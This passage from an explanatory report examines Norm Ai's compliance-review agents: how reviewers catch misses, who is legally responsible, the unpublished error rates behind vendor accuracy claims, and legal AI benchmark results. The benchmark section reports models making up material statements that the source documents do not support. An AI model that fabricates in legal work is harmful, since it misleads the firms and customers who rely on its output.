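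Misses are the more serious problem because, in Ma and Nay's analogy, an alarm can wake an inattentive driver only if it sounds. Cherud Wilkerson raised a similar worry in the title of a 2026 guest column for the trade publication Compliance Week, *AI in compliance: Are we still driving, or just riding shotgun?*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's brochures contain 100 violations in a year, and that the agent and a careful reviewer who reads every line would each catch 90. If their mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer catches nine of the ten violations the agent missed, and only one reaches the public. If the reviewer reads only what the agent flagged, all ten reach the public. The reviewer would also have missed ten working alone, so the firm has become faster but no safer. In practice, the two would probably miss some of the same violations, because subtle ones are hard for both,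 so even careful reading would add less than this example suggests.

Norm Ai replies that its agents give reasons and citations, that the platform logs every action, and that reviewers can overrule any suggestion. The reasons do help with false alarms, because a reviewer who sees that an agent has cited the wrong paragraph can reject the finding in a few seconds, which is much easier than disputing an unexplained score.

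When the agent misses a problem, it raises no flag, so reviewers have no attached reasons to check. The decision tree could help if reviewers also saw the agent's reasons for passing a line. An officer might then notice that the agent had judged the brochure's risk warning prominent enough when it was in small print on the last page. But reading the reasons for every pass would use up much of the time the software saved. A faster method is for someone to read a random sample of documents in full without seeing the agent's findings, then compare the two sets of findings.

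The log is useful mainly after a review. If it showed that an officer had approved 200 findings in ten minutes, a manager or regulator could conclude that the review had become a formality. Norm Ai says that reviewers' feedback makes the agents more accurate over time, but feedback that consists largely of habitual approvals could reinforce the agents' errors.

### Who is legally responsible?

The client remains responsible for what it publishes. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) reminded broker-dealers that FINRA's rules apply to their use of generative AI, as with any other technology, whether they build the tool or get it from someone else. The notice included AI features embedded in other companies' products, which fits a compliance agent inside Word or Copilot. The standards in Rule 2210 also apply whether a person or a machine wrote the communication, so the firm is responsible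 for any promises in its chatbot's output.

The notice explained how existing duties apply to a firm that uses AI, and it created no new ones. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business. If AI is part of that system, FINRA expects the firm's written procedures to cover the model's reliability and accuracy, data privacy and integrity, and how the firm manages risks from the model. The firm should also evaluate the tool before deploying it. The notice doesn't govern investment advisers that are not broker-dealers, but the SEC's Marketing Rule places its duties directly on the adviser, and buying software does not transfer them.

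Norm Ai, as the vendor, takes the same position, since it says it does not give legal advice. A contract might require Norm Ai to compensate a client for some losses, but the client would still have to answer to the regulator.

Responsibility is less settled for AI agents that act on their own. Nay (2026) wrote in April that current law gives "no clarity" about how AI agents can comply in many important areas. One difficulty is intent, which matters in contract, tort and criminal law. Nay argues that the law can often treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional without making the agent a legal person. Even if courts agree, an agent without legal personhood can't pay a fine or lose a license, so for now a regulator would pursue the firm that deployed it.

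## How accurate are the agents, and how good is the evidence?

Norm Ai has not published an error rate for its agents. Two remarks in one client interview put their accuracy at nearly 100%, and the company's other figures are about speed and rejected drafts. Independent tests of general language models give a rough idea of what to expect. The best models get most individual points of a legal task right, but they usually make at least one mistake in a long task.

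### What the company and its clients claim

The accuracy claim comes from Prudential. In January 2026, Norm Ai (2026) published a conversation between its chief operating officer and two Prudential employees, Ashley Cheretes and Lilly Raymond. Raymond, a vice president in marketing, called the accuracy "incredible, almost 100%". An unattributed quotation puts it at "nearly one hundred percent on the issues that matter most" once Norm Ai had calibrated the software. Neither remark comes with a test, a document count or a definition of accuracy.

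"Calibrated" could mean that Legal Engineers adjusted the agents until their findings matched those of Prudential's reviewers. If Prudential then judged accuracy on the same documents, the result would overstate the agents' accuracy on new ones. And if the reviewers' judgments were the standard, any violation that both they and the agents missed would have counted as a correct pass.

The speed claims come from Norm Ai itself. On its undated main product page, the company advertises cuts of "90%+" in total cycle time and "80%+" in the compliance rejection rate, the share of drafts that the compliance department sends back. It doesn't name the client or give the starting point or period.

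In promoting its webinar, also undated, Norm Ai said that rejection rates fell by "up to" 80%, a weaker claim than "80%+" because it makes 80% the largest reduction instead of the smallest. It also said that reviews passing from one business unit to another took 90% less time. The two time figures measure different things. If a brochure takes 20 days from first draft to release, and 10 of those are review between business units, a 90% cut in review time shortens the whole process by only 45%.

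New York Life has given no figures. According to the undated account on Norm Ai's site, the agents are already speeding up the review of selected sales and marketing content. The insurer only "expects" most of the other benefits, such as greater consistency across regulations.

Several of these witnesses have ties to Norm Ai. Raymond has since left Prudential and become a strategic adviser to Norm Ai. That doesn't show Raymond had a stake in the company in January, but it makes the praise harder to treat as a disinterested customer's. New York Life is an investor, and Alex Cook, its head of strategic capabilities, has joined Sandi Tillotson in advising Norm Ai. Nay calls the insurer's dual role as investor and client "uniquely valuable". That may well be true for designing the product, but the investment makes New York Life a less independent reference.

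Prudential is the more independent of the two insurers, but it also credits other AI tools with faster marketing. WRITER, which sells AI writing software, said at its own event that Cheretes and Raymond had used its tools to raise speed to market by 70% and their creative team's capacity by 40% (WRITER, 2025). Both vendors could be right, since writing a brochure and reviewing it are separate steps, but an outsider can't tell how much of any overall improvement at Prudential came from Norm Ai.

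Prudential's continued use of the agents is still some evidence of their accuracy. By January 2026 it was extending them to adviser communications and digital publishing, and a compliance department would soon tire of software that raised a false alarm on every page. The department would take much longer to notice missed violations, because someone else has to find them first, such as a careful second reader, a customer or a regulator.

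### Why faster review is not more accurate review

The time saved is worth money to the client, but it doesn't show how well the tool checks brochures, because a tool that approved every brochure instantly would cut cycle time by nearly 100% without catching any problems.

The rejection rate seems closer to a measure of quality, because better drafts should be rejected less often. Better drafts probably explain part of the drop at Prudential, where marketers now run their material through the agents before compliance staff see it. But rejections would also fall if compliance staff read less closely.

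Another problem at Prudential is that the reviewers use the same platform for their final checks. By then the marketers have already edited the draft in response to what the agents flagged, so the agents will naturally flag little. The drop in rejections therefore partly measures how consistent the agents are from one check to the next, and a violation they missed the first time could easily get past them again.

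A firm that produces more content also needs a lower miss rate to keep violations from rising. Raymond said that Prudential was producing five to ten times as much content as before. Suppose a firm's review process misses one violation in every 200 pieces. At 1,000 pieces a year, that is five violations. At 5,000 to 10,000 pieces, it is 25 to 50, unless the miss rate is five to ten times lower.

### What "almost 100%" could hide

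Suppose an agent checks 1,000 statements, 50 of which violate a rule. It flags 30 of the violations, misses the other 20, and raises no false alarms. Its accuracy is 98%, because it classified 980 of the 1,000 statements correctly, but it missed 40% of the violations. An agent that never flagged anything would still be 95% accurate, because 950 of the statements comply with the rule.

Reviewers might rate this agent even higher than 98%, because every flag they see is correct. Raymond said that the accuracy gives reviewers "peace of mind", and this agent would too. To tell a good agent from this one, a client needs to know what share of violations an agent misses and what share of compliant statements it flags, and Norm Ai has not published either figure.

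Small error rates add up, as the earlier example of 20 questions showed, and an encoded rule can have hundreds of components. If an agent answers 200 questions about a document, gets each one right 99% of the time, and makes its errors independently, the chance that all 200 answers are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so most reviews would contain at least one error. At 99.9% per question, the chance that all 200 are right rises to about 82%.

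Real trees could do better than this for several reasons:

- The agent skips branches that don't apply, so it may answer far fewer than 200 questions.
- Ordinary code answers some of the questions and makes almost no mistakes on them.
- Errors tend to cluster. A model that misreads one table may get five related answers wrong in that document and none wrong in the next.
- Some errors don't change the result. A brochure that breaks two rules still fails if the agent notices only one, although the marketing team then fixes only one.

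They could also do worse. A long brochure might contain 40 statements that each raise 20 questions, for a total of 800 answers. Even if each answer had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance of getting them all right would be only about 45%. Even 99% accuracy may not be possible on a question such as whether a brochure treats risk in a "fair and balanced" way, since experienced lawyers would probably not agree with each other that often.

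### Tests of AI agents on legal work

The most useful recent results come from a benchmark by Harvey, another legal AI company. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice, with more than 75,000 expert-written grading criteria. In one task, the agent receives a folder of documents about a fictional $458 million acquisition. It must find the contract clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risk from each and write a memo for the deal team. The memo must meet 57 criteria, which cover nine issues planted in the documents.

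An agent completes a task only if it meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because either of the missing two could change the deal. The same reasoning applies to compliance review, since a brochure with one overlooked violation still breaks the rule. But the standard is harsh on formatting, because an agent that misses a single formatting criterion fails the whole task.

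Two independent testing companies have run the benchmark on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best of the 44 models in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026, updated November 19), meeting 96.3% of the criteria but completing only 27.1% of the tasks.

The other test, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, adds a check for hallucinations, or statements that the source documents don't support. An agent scores zero on a task if its work contains a material hallucination, one that would mislead the reader on a point of substance. Four of the leading models scored as follows at their highest settings.

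| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

Muse Spark met the most criteria of the four but completed the fewest tasks. This seems to be largely because it made things up more often.

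These results also help test whether errors are independent. The benchmark averages about 60 criteria per task. If the private tasks are similar and Gemini's failures were independent, it would complete about 10% of them (0.963⁶⁰), but it completed 27%. Tasks with few criteria may explain part of the gap, but the failures probably also cluster in certain tasks. If the same is true of Norm Ai's agents, the 13% figure above is too pessimistic.

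The scores also have weaknesses. Language models do the grading, and they can make mistakes too. Before the latest version, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met. Each had made a whole task impossible to complete, so up to 17 of the 120 tasks were affected.

None of this gives an error rate for Norm Ai. The tests gave general models standard tools and long assignments that resemble Norm Law's work more than the review of a two-page brochure. Norm Ai's agents answer narrower questions, with guidance from lawyers, and may do much better. The tests do show that a score of 95% on individual points is weak evidence that a whole document is right.

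### The same question, asked twice

An agent that gives different answers to the same question must be wrong at least some of the time, so consistency sets a limit on accuracy. Norm Ai's *Building the frontier of Agentic Law* reports consistency figures for eight general models, ranging from 80% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to 94% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's models became more consistent from one generation to the next, but OpenAI's slipped slightly, from 90% for GPT-5 to 89% for GPT-5.4. All eight are older than the models in the table above.

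Norm Ai concludes that these models are not ready for high-stakes legal work by themselves. The figures support that conclusion, but it also serves the company's interests, since Norm Ai sells an extra layer of structure. The company has not published a comparable figure for its own agents, which would show how much the structure helps. Cheretes said in the January interview that every compliance comment at Prudential now reflects the same interpretation of policy. But the tree keeps only the interpretation constant, and the model's answers can still vary when it applies that interpretation to a sentence.

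*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) found that some leading models gave varying answers to the same question even with randomness set to zero. One possible cause is that the computer doesn't always add up long series of rounded numbers in the same order. A different order gives a very slightly different total, which can change the answer when the choice is close.

A larger experiment offers some support for Norm Ai's method. *Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025), written by the researcher who ran the experiment, describes tests of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 1,000 runs of each task. On complex tasks, the best model reached the same conclusion by the same reasoning only 57% of the time. For legal analysis (applying the law to new facts), consistency ranged from 17% to 61% on complex tasks and from 62% to 92% on simpler ones, which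 had fewer and shorter parts. *Same Question, Different Answers* therefore recommends splitting long questions into short ones, as Norm Ai's trees do. The models tested are now well out of date, so newer ones may gain more or less from this.

The author also recommends asking the same question several times. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are random, the majority answer from three runs is right about 97% of the time. Repeating the question doesn't correct an error that occurs on every run, such as one caused by mistaken guidance in the tree.

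### What the Legal AGI Lab has measured

Norm Ai's research group, the Legal AGI Lab, has so far published little that bears on compliance. Norm Ai's *Benchmarking* lists six publications from 2023 to 2025. The best known is LegalBench (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tasks that Nay helped write. It was an important early test, but models have changed so much since then that its original results are out of date. Grupen and colleagues also class it among the tests of short questions rather than long assignments.

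The Lab's plans are more relevant. According to Norm Ai's *The Legal AGI Lab*, the Lab is benchmarking AI agents on advanced legal reasoning with partners from Norm Law and simulating how agents behave in regulatory compliance. It also wants to find out whether legal professionals can tell an agent's work from an expert's. It has not released results from these projects. Even if professionals couldn't tell the difference, that would show only that the agent's work looks like an expert's, and experts also miss violations.

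The Lab's "intentionality scores" are expert ratings of behavior that a court might treat as a sign of intent, such as autonomy, persistence toward a goal, and departing from the original instructions while still pursuing a recognizable aim. They don't measure quality, and the last trait could be a fault in a compliance agent. *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective* (Nay, 2026) reports that scores rose from 7.39 for Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to 9.48 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. This compares a small model with a large one, so size may explain some of the rise.

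Norm Ai probably has better data than it has published. Nay told the American Arbitration Association that developers can benchmark and systematically study what an agent can and can't do. The tests by attorneys that Norm Ai describes should also produce some record of misses and false alarms.

### Outside tests

Independent researchers have tested other legal AI products, with mixed results. Stanford researchers asked commercial legal research tools several kinds of questions, including some with false premises. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, reported that the tools hallucinated on at least one in six queries. The study later appeared in a journal as *Hallucination-Free* (2025).

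A later comparison, Vals AI (2025), reported more favorable results. Both specialized legal products and ChatGPT could answer legal research questions very accurately. The specialized products scored six points higher on average for citing relevant and valid sources, a modest advantage but a useful one for lawyers, who have to check the citations.

No comparable test, regulator's finding, or detailed critical review of Norm Ai's agents seems to be public. The lack of a regulator's finding is only weak evidence that the agents work well. The client is responsible for what it publishes, so the public record of a case over a missed violation might never mention the software.
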